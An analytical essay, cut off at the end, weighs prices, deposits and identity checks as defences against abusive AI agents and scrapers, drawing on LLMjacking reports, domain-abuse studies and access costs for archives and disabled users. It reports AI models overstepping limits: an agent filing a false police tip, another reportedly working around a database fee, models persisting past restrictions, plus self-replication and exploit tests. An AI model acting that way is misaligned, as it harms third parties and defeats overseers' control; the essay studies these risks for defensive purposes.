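Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to visit randomly selected pages on real websites, invent example tasks and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts and personal data, but not form submissions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

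A one-cent charge would probably have stopped this tip, though nobody has repeated the test with a price on the form. Anthropic had forbidden purchases and the agent presumably had no wallet, so a $100 charge or a plain 403 error would have worked just as well. If the agent had carried a $10 allowance and permission to spend it, one cent would hardly have mattered. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task, so there was no gain for a price to outweigh.

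A deposit might have deterred the model less reliably than a fee. The model submitted a form that no instruction had ruled out, and it might have put down a refundable deposit for the same reason, since that isn't obviously a purchase. The risk of losing the money would have had little effect, because the model wasn't weighing the consequences. But a deposit might have alerted Anthropic sooner. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. If the site had kept a deposit when its filter flagged the tip, Anthropic's accounts would have been short by that amount in July, and someone checking them might have asked why. Police have good reason not to require deposits, though, because witnesses would have to pay them too.

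In another incident in the report, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database "without paying the fee" during a researcher's statistics project. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, describe what appears to be the same incident, in which the model collected total vote counts that Georgia normally sells. The Georgia secretary of state's office disputes this, maintaining that the model bypassed no paywall and that the data was on a free public site, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026).

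If Anthropic's account is right, a model encountered a price and worked around it. Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A price is another restriction to such an agent, so it will work only if the server withholds the data until someone pays and there is no other way to reach the same data. There seem to be no published trials comparing how often agents work around a 402 and a 403.

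Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that, in testing, blocked all the described cases. These controls address the cause more directly than a price on each website could, but a site's owner can't check whether the operator of an unattested agent has similar controls.

### What stolen money is worth to a thief

Criminals do weigh costs and gains, so the deterrence condition applies to them with one change. Let θ be the value of a stolen dollar to the thief in its best other use, as a fraction of its face value. If a thief can turn $100 of stolen credit into only $30 of money to keep, θ is 0.3. By spending *c* on requests, the thief gives up only θ*c*, so the price deters only if

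θ*c* > *v*.

When θ is 1, this is the original condition. When θ is 0.3, the price has to be more than three times as high to have the same effect.

If a thief has $100,000 and every site charges one cent per request, the money buys 10 million requests. The table uses gains from earlier examples, including the 0.1 cents per message that Laurie and Clayton thought a spammer could charge.

| What the thief does | Requests | Price | Gain | The price deters if θ is above |
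|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies PatronView as a hobby | 1.5 million | $15,000 | $500 | 0.03 |
| Sends spam | 10 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| Copies PatronView to compete with it | 1.5 million | $15,000 | $10,000 | 0.67 |
| Defrauds members of a forum | 1,000 | $10 | $5,000 | 500 |

The price can't deter the targeted fraud in the last row, because that would require θ to be more than 1, its maximum. The fraud's 1,000 requests cost $10 of somebody else's money, and no thief will give up $5,000 to save that. Even at θ = 1, the site would need to charge more than $5 per request to deter the fraud, and honest members wouldn't pay that much.

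The answer is less clear for spam. The thief in the table spends $100,000 of stolen money to earn $10,000, which is worthwhile only if no other use of the money would bring in more. If θ is 0.3, the thief would do better to cash out and keep $30,000.

Even when a price doesn't deter a thief, it limits how many requests the thief can make. The stolen money runs out after 10 million requests, even if the thief has no other use for it. Spammers were sending about 47 billion messages a day in 2004, so 10 million would have been about 18 seconds' worth. At one cent each, a full day's spam would have cost $470 million. A price can therefore limit mass abuse without discouraging the abuser, but the limit doesn't stop a harmful act that takes only a few requests.

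Stolen money weakens deposits in the same way. An abuser who has a probability *q* of losing a stolen deposit *D* has an expected loss of only *q*θ*D*. The recipe site needed a deposit of more than $250 to deter a fraudster who expected to make $50 and had a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If the deposit is stolen and θ is 0.3, the site would need more than $833. The site would also have to return each deposit to the wallet that paid it. Otherwise, a fraudster could launder stolen money by having the deposit refunded to a different wallet, and some thieves might pay deposits just to do that.

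Stolen payment cards bring a further problem, because cardholders can reverse the charge. Stolen cards are in large supply, and the *Nilson Report*, a card-industry newsletter, put worldwide losses to card fraud at $33.8 billion for 2023. If a thief puts down a $25 deposit with a stolen card and the site keeps it, the cardholder can get the $25 back, and the site usually owes its payment company a dispute fee. At a fee of $15, which is typical in the United States, the site ends up $15 worse off than if it had asked for no deposit. Thieves can also use a small purchase to check that a stolen card still works, so a site that sold cheap access by card could attract thieves who had no interest in its pages.

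### An argument from 2009

One reply is that thieves have better uses for stolen resources than spending them on websites. People made this argument in January 2009, soon after the pseudonymous programmer Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin, which uses proof-of-work to protect its record of payments and to create new coins. On a cryptography mailing list, Jonathan Thornburg worried that spammers with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, would get through any filter that charged per email, because the computers' owners would pay.

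Finney (2009), in *Re: Bitcoin v0.1 released*, answered that if solved puzzles became money, computers would no longer sit idle. Owners would expect their machines to earn something, notice when a botnet took the earnings, and take more care to keep botnets out. But Finney added that botnet operators could limit themselves to 10 per cent of each machine's capacity, which the owner might not notice. Frantz replied that operators already worked hard to keep rivals off the machines they had hijacked, and might become legitimate security firms paid in work tokens.

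Even the weaker version would have helped against spam. In Laurie and Clayton's 2004 calculation, a million hijacked machines could each send 250 emails a day if each email required a 346-second puzzle. At a tenth of their capacity, they could send 25 million a day in total, or about one spam per thousand legitimate emails. That meets the stricter of the calculation's two targets without making the puzzle harder for honest senders.

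Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin v0.1 released*, suggested another obstacle the next day. If each email carried a payment that the recipient could spend, people would set up huge numbers of fake mailboxes to collect payments from spammers without reading the messages. With *k* fake mailboxes for every real one, a spammer pays 1 + *k* times as much to reach a person, and the condition becomes

θ(1 + *k*)*c* > *v*.

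If an email costs one cent to send, each real reader earns the spammer 0.1 cents and θ is only 0.05, spam becomes unprofitable once fake mailboxes outnumber real ones. A website could similarly charge scrapers for decoy pages of nonsense, provided the scrapers couldn't recognise them and honest agents didn't buy them by mistake. The payments must be real money, because nobody can reuse a solved Hashcash or Anubis puzzle. Nakamoto also expected spammers without botnets to buy tokens from the people collecting them, so some of the payments would be used to send more spam.

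Finney's first prediction hasn't come true for ordinary computers. Specialised machines took over Bitcoin mining, and most people earn nothing from their laptops, so they have no missing income to notice. Criminals do use hijacked machines to mine other cryptocurrencies, which is called *cryptojacking*, so stolen processor time has another use and its θ is above zero. Even so, a botnet operator can afford a website's puzzles. By the earlier estimate, the puzzles at kernel.org cost all its scrapers together $2.40 a day, which would be a small loss of mining income for the operator.

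### Stolen AI accounts

Thieves can now sell access to language models, which makes it a better test of the argument. The security industry calls the theft *LLMjacking*. A thief steals a company's credentials for an AI or cloud service and runs models at the company's expense. According to Business Standard (2026), the thief may not care about the company's data. The account is valuable because the thief can use it for their own work and to pass on other people's requests.

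Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents investigated this year by Mandiant, Google's security business. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Some criminals now specialise in stealing access and others in reselling it. Google expects the trade to become a higher priority for criminals than cryptojacking.

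Attempts at such theft are common. Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Techzine describes the campaign as a supply chain in which separate groups found exposed systems, tested them and sold access to them.

Resale prices give a rough idea of θ. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one service offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. That puts θ between 0.24 and 0.6. The true figure is probably much lower, because the victim pays for tokens, and a customer with unlimited use can run through far more than $250 worth. Google linked the same service to someone who made over 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. If the service had 1,000 subscribers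 and this one theft supplied them for a month, it would have taken in $60,000 for almost $1 million of access, which makes θ about 0.06.

Stolen access can also become worthless as soon as someone notices the bill, because the victim can then cancel the credential. For access that the thief can't sell before that, θ is zero. The argument about better uses is weakest here, because it assumes that spending on one thing means going without another. A thief with more access than customers can spend the surplus without giving up a sale.

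These sums matter for puzzles that a language model has to solve. At Claude Haiku 5.5's price, a reasoning gate that takes 46,000 tokens costs 2.3 cents to solve. Stolen access worth $1 million would cover more than 40 million of these gates. At a θ of 0.06, the thief would give up about 0.14 cents for each one. That is slightly less than the thief would give up by paying PatronView's 0.2-cent fee with money that wasn't stolen, even though the gate's listed cost is more than ten times that fee.

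Finney's point about owners noticing applies better here than it did to home computers. A company that receives a $100,000 bill for one day will investigate. A more patient thief could take a little from each of many accounts, much as Finney expected botnet operators to do. The thief would make less from each account but might keep access to it for longer. The reselling services already pool credentials from many victims.

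### Agents that gather resources for themselves

The incidents Anthropic has published don't show a model building up resources for its own purposes. In its September assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, each incident involved a single copy of Claude, and no model tried to hide the evidence. However, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Straying from a task in this way is dangerous, but it is different from saving up money for later.

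*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses 86 tasks to test whether agents have the skills to copy themselves and keep running without help, including gathering resources, but not whether they would try to. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, with ten attempts at each. The models could rent computing power from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks, so in these tests identity checks were a bigger obstacle than payment.

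Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) looked at theft more directly in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*. They had agents search 2,849 recently launched smart contracts for flaws, on a simulated blockchain so that nobody lost money. The agents found two previously unknown flaws that would have let them take $3,694. Running GPT-5, one of the models, cost $3,476, or 94 cents for every dollar it could have stolen.

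If stealing a dollar costs 94 cents, it is hardly easier than earning one, so an agent that steals would have about as much reason to care about a price as an honest agent. But the cost of running models has fallen. If it fell tenfold, as the price of Anthropic's small model has, stealing a dollar would cost about 9 cents. An agent that could always replace a dollar for 9 cents would lose only 9 cents by spending it, whatever the value of θ. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones used in both studies, so those models' failures in 2025 are poor evidence of what agents can't do now.

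θ is hard to guess for an agent with aims of its own. A human thief values stolen money below its face value because it is hard to launder into money that is safe to spend on a house or a car. An agent that wanted only computing power and access to websites could spend stolen stablecoins directly, so it might value them at close to face value. If it also had long-term plans that always needed more money, it would spend unusually carefully, and a price would deter it from anything that did little for those plans. An agent with one overriding aim, and more money than the aim required, would pay any price it could afford. The price would limit how much it did without changing what it chose to do.

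Charging for access could also give rogue agents a reason to steal money. If every useful site required payment, an agent that wanted to keep working outside anyone's authority would need money to do so, whereas it would have less use for money on a free web.

### Can a payment help to identify the payer?

A payment leaves a record, unlike a solved puzzle, which can't be used to identify who solved it. That record can help the site or the police afterwards, even if the price deterred nobody. Thornburg doubted in 2009 that this would work for digital money. He argued that if a million hijacked computers each sent 10 cents to another botnet across the world, the $100,000 would seem very hard to trace. Finney accepted the point and suggested that Bitcoin could run in a less anonymous form, with transfers linked to individuals.

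Payments on public blockchains have turned out to be easier to trace than Thornburg feared, but tracing them often doesn't identify a person. A thief could split $100,000 among 10,000 wallets with $10 each, enough for 1,000 one-cent requests per wallet. Researchers could probably tell that the wallets belonged together, as Ling and colleagues did with 337 wallets that shared a source of funds. They would still need to know who controlled the source, and in TRM's study hardly any agent wallets had an identified owner. Researchers can usually identify a person only when the payments lead to an exchange or another business that has checked its customers' identities.

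Recovering the money is harder still. Circle, which issues USDC, can block any address from sending or receiving the token, and generally does so when the law or a court requires it. Ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has no issuer who can do this. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69 per cent of the money was still traceable, 28 per cent had "gone dark" and less than 4 per cent was frozen. Thieves holding USDC are more likely to lose it, but they can often exchange it for something else before anyone blocks the address.

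Facilitators can act faster. Coinbase does its screening before the site serves the page, so a flagged wallet gets nothing. This works only if somebody has already reported the theft and traced the money to that wallet. A thief who creates a wallet and spends from it within an hour has a good chance of getting through.

These controls lower θ, because a thief finds it harder to turn stolen coins into ordinary money when exchanges refuse them. A lower θ makes the thief more willing to spend the coins on web access at any site that will take them. A site that accepted payments without screening them could therefore attract more stolen money as the rest of the financial system improved its checks.

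The delay also affects which harms tracing and freezing can prevent. The person behind the $1 million bill made about 17 calls a second. At that rate, the 10 million requests that $100,000 buys would take almost a week, and freezing the money after a day would prevent about 85 per cent of them. The 1,000 requests for a targeted fraud would take about a minute. Freezing, like the price itself, therefore helps against abuse that takes many requests. It might still help compensate the victims of a targeted fraud if the thief has left enough money in the wallet.

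In one way, a wallet gives a site more leverage over an unknown agent than a Web Bot Auth signature from an unfamiliar domain. An agent that abandons a domain only has to buy a new one, but an agent that abandons a frozen wallet loses the money in it. The agent can limit that loss by keeping only a few dollars in each wallet. If a wallet holds $10, 24 minutes of work by an investigator paid $25 an hour would cost as much as the wallet contains.

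Payments from stolen wallets and accounts can also implicate the wrong person. If a thief pays from a company's hijacked wallet, the payment appears to come from a customer with a good history, and anyone who traces it through the ledger will find the victim. The victim can at least confirm the theft and cancel the credentials. If sites trusted older wallets more than new ones, thieves would have more reason to steal older wallets.

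Payment records are most useful for agents that stray, since their operators are usually honest and have no reason to hide. The false tip in Philadelphia had empty name and contact fields. If it had come with a one-cent payment from a wallet registered to Anthropic, the police could have asked the wallet's provider whose agent had sent it, and Anthropic might have learned of the problem in July.

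## Where prices and identity checks have both been tried, which reduced abuse more?

For domain names, identity checks seem to have reduced fraud more than modest price rises have, but a fee of 20 cents eliminated most of one kind of bulk abuse. Domain names provide the best evidence because criminals buy them in large numbers, prices range from nothing to more than $50, and some sellers require much more information about the buyer than others. An agent that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth also needs a web address for its key, so the price of a domain is a rough guide to *i*, the cost of a new identity.

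A *registry* runs each domain ending, such as .com or .cn, and *registrars* sell names under it to the public. ICANN, which coordinates the system, funded the most detailed study of which registrars criminals prefer.

### Which sellers attract phishers

In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving away passwords or card details. They started with 534,000 web addresses that people had reported for phishing between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude innocent sites that criminals had hacked, they kept a domain only if it was registered less than 90 days before the report and a registrar or registry shut it down within a month after the report. This left 28,000 domains, and the researchers had details of the seller's prices and services for 14,474 of them.

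They then counted the phishing domains for 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. The highest count was 1,807, for .top names sold by the registrar NameSilo. Their model predicts the count as

exp(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + β₁₄*x*₁₄),

where each *x* is a feature of the offer, such as its price. Increasing one *x* by 1 multiplies the predicted count by e^β. For a discount of $1, β is 0.398, so the model predicts 1.49 times as many phishing domains, or 49 per cent more.

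| Feature of the offer | β | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|---|
| Regular price $1 lower | 0.068 | 7% more |
| Discount $1 larger | 0.398 | 49% more |
| Free web hosting | 0.632 | 88% more |
| Free DNS service, which directs visitors to the site | 1.113 | 205% more |
| Programs can open accounts or register names | 1.608 | About 400% more |
| Seller accepts cryptocurrency | 0.261 | 30% more |
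| Seller accepts bank transfers | −1.345 | 74% fewer |
| Seller checks the buyer's email or phone before the sale | −1.214 | 70% fewer |
| Restrictions on who may register | −1.005 | 63% fewer |

The restrictions include requirements to show identification, live in a certain country or belong to a profession. Dividing the estimate for restrictions (1.005) by the estimate for each dollar of regular price (0.068) gives about 15, so restrictions were associated with about the same reduction as a $15 rise in the regular price. That would be a steep rise, since nearly half the phishing domains cost $2 or less. But using the discount estimate instead gives only $2.53. A phisher should care about the final price, not whether it includes a discount, so the discount estimate probably reflects something else about sellers that run promotions.

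Registrar size may be one explanation, because the model doesn't include how many domains each registrar sells, and a popular promotion brings in more buyers of every kind. Other estimates also suggest that the model is picking up unmeasured differences between registrars. Free security certificates were associated with 81 per cent fewer phishing domains, although it is hard to see why they would deter phishers. A tool for searching 5,000 names at once was associated with about 78 per cent fewer, even though phishers often buy in bulk. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) accordingly describes the percentages as correlations.

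A second model accounts better for registrar size by comparing the phishing domains with 15,400 legitimate ones chosen to reflect the registrars' market shares. In this model, the regular price, automated registration, payment methods, and email and phone checks made no clear difference to the odds that a domain was malicious. Each dollar of discount raised the odds by 1.3 per cent, and restrictions lowered them by 19 per cent. Restrictions therefore had about the same effect as removing a $16 discount, which is larger than any discount on the phishing domains.

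With restrictions, the number of phishing domains falls by 63 per cent, but their odds relative to legitimate ones fall by only 19 per cent. These figures come from two different models, but together they roughly imply that restricted names also attract about half as many legitimate buyers. This suggests that much of the 63 per cent fall reflects smaller markets. The remaining effect still favours restrictions over price. It is less clear whether checking an email address or phone number reduces abuse much, perhaps because criminals can easily get temporary ones.

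Some phishers probably weren't spending their own money. A few paid far more than they needed to, including $69 for usps.bar, which imitates the US postal service. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that price matters less to criminals with plenty of stolen cards or cryptocurrency. Card payment was available for 99.7 per cent of the phishing domains, but the data don't show how anyone paid. If stolen cards were common, the study would underestimate how strongly a price deters people spending their own money.

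### China raised the price and demanded papers on the same day

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined what happened when the registry for China's .cn domains changed its rules. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan, or about 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought many to put in their emails. On 14 December 2009, the registry began requiring paperwork, which included company credentials and a stamped seal, according to the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus (2009). The lowest reported price also rose to 69 yuan, or about $10.

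Liu and colleagues tracked the domains in three collections of spam and on a blacklist, and looked up registration dates for a random sample of 1,000. New .cn registrations by spammers almost disappeared within days. Spammers began buying Russian .ru names instead, and by mid-January they were registering as many .ru names as they had .cn names. They kept using .cn names in spam for another six weeks, apparently because they had stocked up under the old rules. The total volume of spam didn't change.

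The move was so sudden that the new rules very probably caused it. Much of the fall came shortly before the official announcement, but Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers had inside information. A spammer who used 1,000 names a week would have seen the weekly cost rise from at most $150 to $10,000, and would also have needed documents for every name. Either change might have been enough to drive spammers away, and the episode can't show which one did. Liu and colleagues concluded that spammers are sensitive to price because they moved to the next cheapest domain ending, .ru, but that move also let them avoid the Chinese paperwork.

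Phishers similarly switched suppliers when free domains disappeared. Freenom, which gave away names under five country endings, including Tokelau's .tk, stopped taking registrations in January 2023. *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023), by the cybercrime consultancy Interisle, reports that phishers had used Freenom's names in 14 per cent of attacks worldwide in past years. In the year from May 2023, new endings such as .top, many of them cheap, accounted for 42 per cent of the domains reported for phishing, up from 25 per cent, according to Domain Name Wire (2024). Phishing on subdomains, which many website-building services give away, rose by 51 per cent. The total number of attacks still grew by nearly 50,000, to just under 1.9 million, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape Studies*. Meta had sued Freenom, so price wasn't the only pressure on the company, but its closure shows how easily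 phishers can replace one cheap supplier with another.

Liu and colleagues argue that raising the minimum price at every registry would slow spammers down, but raising the price at only one mostly sends them to others.

### A price without new identity checks

ICANN had introduced a nearly universal price the year before to stop *domain tasting*. A registrar could return a new name within five days for a full refund. Some registrars registered millions of names, tested whether advertisements on them made money, and returned nearly all of them. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the number of returns before and after the charge.

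| Month | Charge for each return above the free allowance | Names returned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Nothing | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more at most registries | 58,218 |

The 20-cent charge cut returns by 84 per cent in a month, and the higher charge brought the total reduction to 99.7 per cent. The sharp fall after each increase is strong evidence that price was the cause. Buyers kept 2.12 million new .com names in June 2008 and 2.08 million in April 2009, so the charges don't seem to have driven away ordinary customers.

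By the condition *c* > *v*, most of these names must have been worth less than 20 cents to the companies testing them. The companies also could not easily move to other domain endings, because the charge covered .com, .net and most other general-purpose ones at once.

But ICANN already knew whom it was charging. It vets registrars and has contracts with them, so stolen cards would have been of little use to them. Each registrar could also return 50 names or 10 per cent of its net new registrations, whichever was greater, without paying. To claim a second allowance, a registrar would have had to get a new identity accredited, but a website that gave an allowance to every unidentified agent would be open to a Sybil attack. The offenders were also easy to find. A single registrar, NameKing, made nearly 40 per cent of the .com returns in July (Rodenbaugh, 2008, *ICANN News Alert*).

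### Identity checks without a reported price change

Denmark provides the opposite case. In November 2017, a study for DIFO, which is responsible for the .dk ending, found 3,075 online shops that were probably scams, or 6.73 per cent of all .dk shops. DIFO then required Danish customers to prove their identity with the national electronic ID, and assessed the risk of each foreign customer. By the end of March 2018, there were 475 suspected scam shops, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that only about 50 were left after stricter checks on foreign customers, which is about 98 per cent fewer than in November 2017.

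DIFO also shut down names whose owners couldn't or wouldn't identify themselves. Scammers therefore lost names they had already bought, while the spammers in China could keep using theirs for weeks. That makes the link to the checks convincing, though DIFO commissioned the figures and had an interest in a good result. The study also didn't establish whether the scammers opened shops under other domain endings, which seems likely given what happened with .cn.

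Identity checks don't always work this well. According to ICANN, .cn still requires identification but is among the most abused domain endings, while .dk has little abuse. ICANN attributes the difference to how well each registry carries out its checks and to wider circumstances. Denmark could rely on an electronic ID that nearly every citizen already had, which is harder to fake than a photocopied document.

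The charge on tasting and the Danish identity checks produced similar reductions, but in very different kinds of abuse. Tasting earned a few cents per name and needed millions of names, so a charge worked against it. A fake shop needs one name and can take $50 or more from a single customer, enough to cover any ordinary charge. Even $6.75 would hardly matter to its owner, but identity checks reduced this kind of fraud.

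### What carries over to AI agents

The .cn and Freenom cases suggest that results from a single site can overstate how much a policy reduces abuse. Abuse may fall sharply at a website that starts charging because the agents have moved to a cheaper site, whose owner then has more abuse to deal with. Some agents can't move so easily. A spammer can use almost any domain ending, but a scraper that wants PatronView's donor records may not find them elsewhere.

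Phishers also have to keep buying domain names, because blocklists quickly make the old ones useless. But an agent may need only one account to do serious harm, so the domain studies probably overestimate how much a price per account would deter agents from targeted fraud.

Punishing abuse after the fact is less useful when the abuse happens quickly. In the INFERMAL data, phishing domains stayed up for about an hour on average after a blocklist reported them, and faster shutdowns had almost no effect on which sellers phishers chose. One thief used stolen AI access to make 17 calls a second, a rate at which an agent could send about 61,000 requests in an hour. Requiring money or identification before access can stop an agent before it sends any requests.

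Agents may also weaken some of the protection registrars have now. Registrars that let programs open accounts or buy names had about five times as many phishing domains, although this difference didn't clearly hold up in the comparison with legitimate domains. If automation matters, registrars that don't offer it may be safer partly because filling in their forms takes work, and an agent that can use an ordinary browser removes much of that work. Email and phone checks may lose value for the same reason.

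Stronger identity checks could be easier for some honest agents than for people. A company can prove who it is once and have its agents sign every request, while a person may have to photograph a passport for each new service. An agent can't get a passport, so a home-made assistant depends on its owner to go through the check. Rogue agents struggled with identity checks in the 2025 RepliBench tests, but they could use stolen documents or buy an account that someone else has already verified. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that people already sell years-old social media accounts with believable histories, and suggests that a site could still detect such an account when its behaviour changes abruptly.

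There is very little direct evidence from agents. jaz (2026), who helps run the social media server toot.wales, describes a policy that charges AI agents $100 for an account and $10 per email, and requires them to name a human owner. One agent opened an account before reading the policy, then wrote that it couldn't meet the terms and asked for the account to be deleted. As with .cn, the price and the identity requirement applied together, so it isn't clear whether either would have been enough alone. The agent had also volunteered that it was an AI, which a fraudster's agent would have no reason to do.

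## Who is priced out, and can that be repaired?

A flat price shuts out some honest visitors along with abusers, and most ways of making it fairer require checking visitors' identities. The agent that asked toot.wales to delete its account may have been harmless, but it couldn't meet the terms. Archives, researchers and people with little money have a similar problem when a site charges by the page. Exemptions and free quotas would help them, but a scraper would also claim these as many times as it could.

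### What a million pages cost

A million pages cost $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each and $10,000 at one cent each. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's pay per crawl allows the lower price, but Godberry Studios gives the minimum as one cent.

The table applies both prices to a year of crawling. Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation, copies part of the web every month and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 crawl has 2.2 billion pages, and its 12 monthly crawls since December 2025 add up to 25.8 billion. The AI company in the table crawls the same amount. The university group and the search engine are invented examples.

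| Buyer | Pages a year | At 0.1 cents | At 1 cent | Money to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 25.8 billion | $25.8 million | $258 million | About $50 million a year, which OpenAI reportedly pays one publisher, News Corp |
| University group | 1 million | $1,000 | $10,000 | A $20,000 budget for data |
| Small search engine | 1.2 billion | $1.2 million | $12 million | $12 million a year from 100,000 subscribers |
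| Common Crawl | 25.8 billion | $25.8 million | $258 million | No sales, because the copies are free |

An AI company would notice the higher bill, but it can reuse stored pages and spread the cost over its customers. If it pays one cent for a page and uses it in 1,000 answers, each answer costs 0.001 cents more, while a student whose agent reads the page once pays the whole cent for a single use.

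The search engine has to fetch its pages again every month to stay current, so at one cent a page it would spend its entire income on crawling. Google is less exposed to such charges because site owners have a good reason to let it in free: it sends them readers, which a new search engine can't do yet.

These totals assume that every page has a price. If only one page in a hundred did, Common Crawl would owe $258,000 or $2.58 million a year. It would more likely skip those pages and leave gaps in its archive.

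### Archives and researchers

Few archives have had to pay so far, but many sites refuse them outright. In tests in October 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that 25.3 per cent of popular sites refused a program when it used the name of Common Crawl's crawler but served it when it claimed to be Chrome. Almost as many, 23.1 per cent, refused the default name of a common Python download tool, which researchers who write their own scripts often use. Only 5.7 per cent refused an invented research bot.

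News publishers are also restricting access by the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine keeps old copies of web pages. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, counted 382 news sites that restricted the Archive's crawlers in robots.txt in May 2026, up by more than half since January. The publishers object that AI companies train on archived articles without permission or payment, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. The Archive replies that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers, limits request rates and watches for scraping.

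Charging AI companies for pages would give them another reason to copy from archives, where the same pages are free. A publisher might therefore exempt an archive from payment only if the archive prevented bulk copying. The Internet Archive already tries to prevent it. Common Crawl couldn't do so without giving up its purpose, which is to let people download billions of pages at once.

Some researchers also have a legal right to copy pages, but a payment system sends a 402 ("Payment Required") response to everyone who hasn't paid, regardless of that right. *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl*, a statement by Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes free copyright licences, warns that badly designed systems could obstruct noncommercial research in the European Union and fair use in the United States.

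### A person who wants one page

A site that means to charge crawlers for bulk access can easily end up charging a person who wants a single page. squirrelscan's *HTTP 402 for crawlers*, the documentation for a website auditing tool, warns about sites that serve a page free to a browser but demand payment from Claude-User, the name Anthropic's software uses when it fetches a page because somebody asked about it.

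The person using an agent may never learn that a page had a price. An agent without a wallet has to answer without the page, or from whatever the refusal contained. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* tested this with six language models and 38 pages that sites had refused to serve. The share of pages where the refusal materially changed the answer was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than the share where answers changed between two normal browser visits. Most of the refusals were 403s, but an unpaid 402 also withholds the page.

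Some people have no practical way to give an agent money. The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2025* estimates that about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. Stablecoins don't solve this everywhere, because some countries restrict them, and China declared cryptocurrency transactions illegal in 2021. Among people who can pay, the same price takes very different shares of their income. A $10 allowance for 1,000 pages is 5 per cent of a day's pay for someone who earns $200 a day and two days' pay for someone who earns $5. Refundable deposits also exclude people who don't have the money to put down.

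Charging agents can also make disabled people pay for pages that others read free. A blind person who uses a screen reader in an ordinary browser looks like any other reader to the recipe site and pays nothing. If they instead ask an agent to fetch and describe pages, the site may charge the agent. At one cent a page, 50 pages a day would cost $182.50 a year. Marro and colleagues include accessibility tools among the useful software that blanket blocking and CAPTCHAs already obstruct. There seem to be no published figures on how often such tools receive a 402.

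Price also matters more to people who run small models. Paying one cent for a page costs far more than having a small model read it, and someone who runs a free model on their own laptop may have almost no other expense. Using reasoning gates instead could also exclude small models, since the weaker models in the 2025 trials couldn't solve the hard puzzles.

### Slow phones and unusual browsers

Proof-of-work costs no money, but it takes longer on a cheap phone. trycap.dev's *Benchmark* gives solving times for Cap, a proof-of-work program that sites use in place of a CAPTCHA. The last column gives estimated times for a puzzle 16 times as hard, one step up on Anubis's usual scale.

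| Device | Measured time | Time if 16 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone SE (2020) | 0.80 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Samsung Galaxy A34 | 0.80 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Google Pixel 7 | 0.42 seconds | 6.8 seconds |
| Google Pixel 9 | 0.41 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| M3 MacBook | 0.21 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

At the measured difficulty, hardly anyone would give up waiting. The slowest phone takes about 3.8 times as long as the laptop, close to the factor of four that Laurie and Clayton used for email. But the benchmark leaves out older phones, and some sites set much harder puzzles, such as the one that took semiquaver's iPhone 17 three minutes. Zakaria calls Anubis a "regressive tax", which seems fair, since scrapers can use faster solvers and most phone owners can't.

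A browser with scripts switched off can't get past these puzzles unless the site offers an alternative, such as Anubis's self-reloading page. Other checks can also block unusual browsers. In the October tests, 10.4 per cent of sites refused a simple program that identified itself as Chrome but didn't run a full browser. The tests used only software, but a person with a text-only browser could run into the same rules. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) acknowledges that existing checks are harder on people who use phones, VPNs or a browser's reading mode.

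### What a site loses when agents leave

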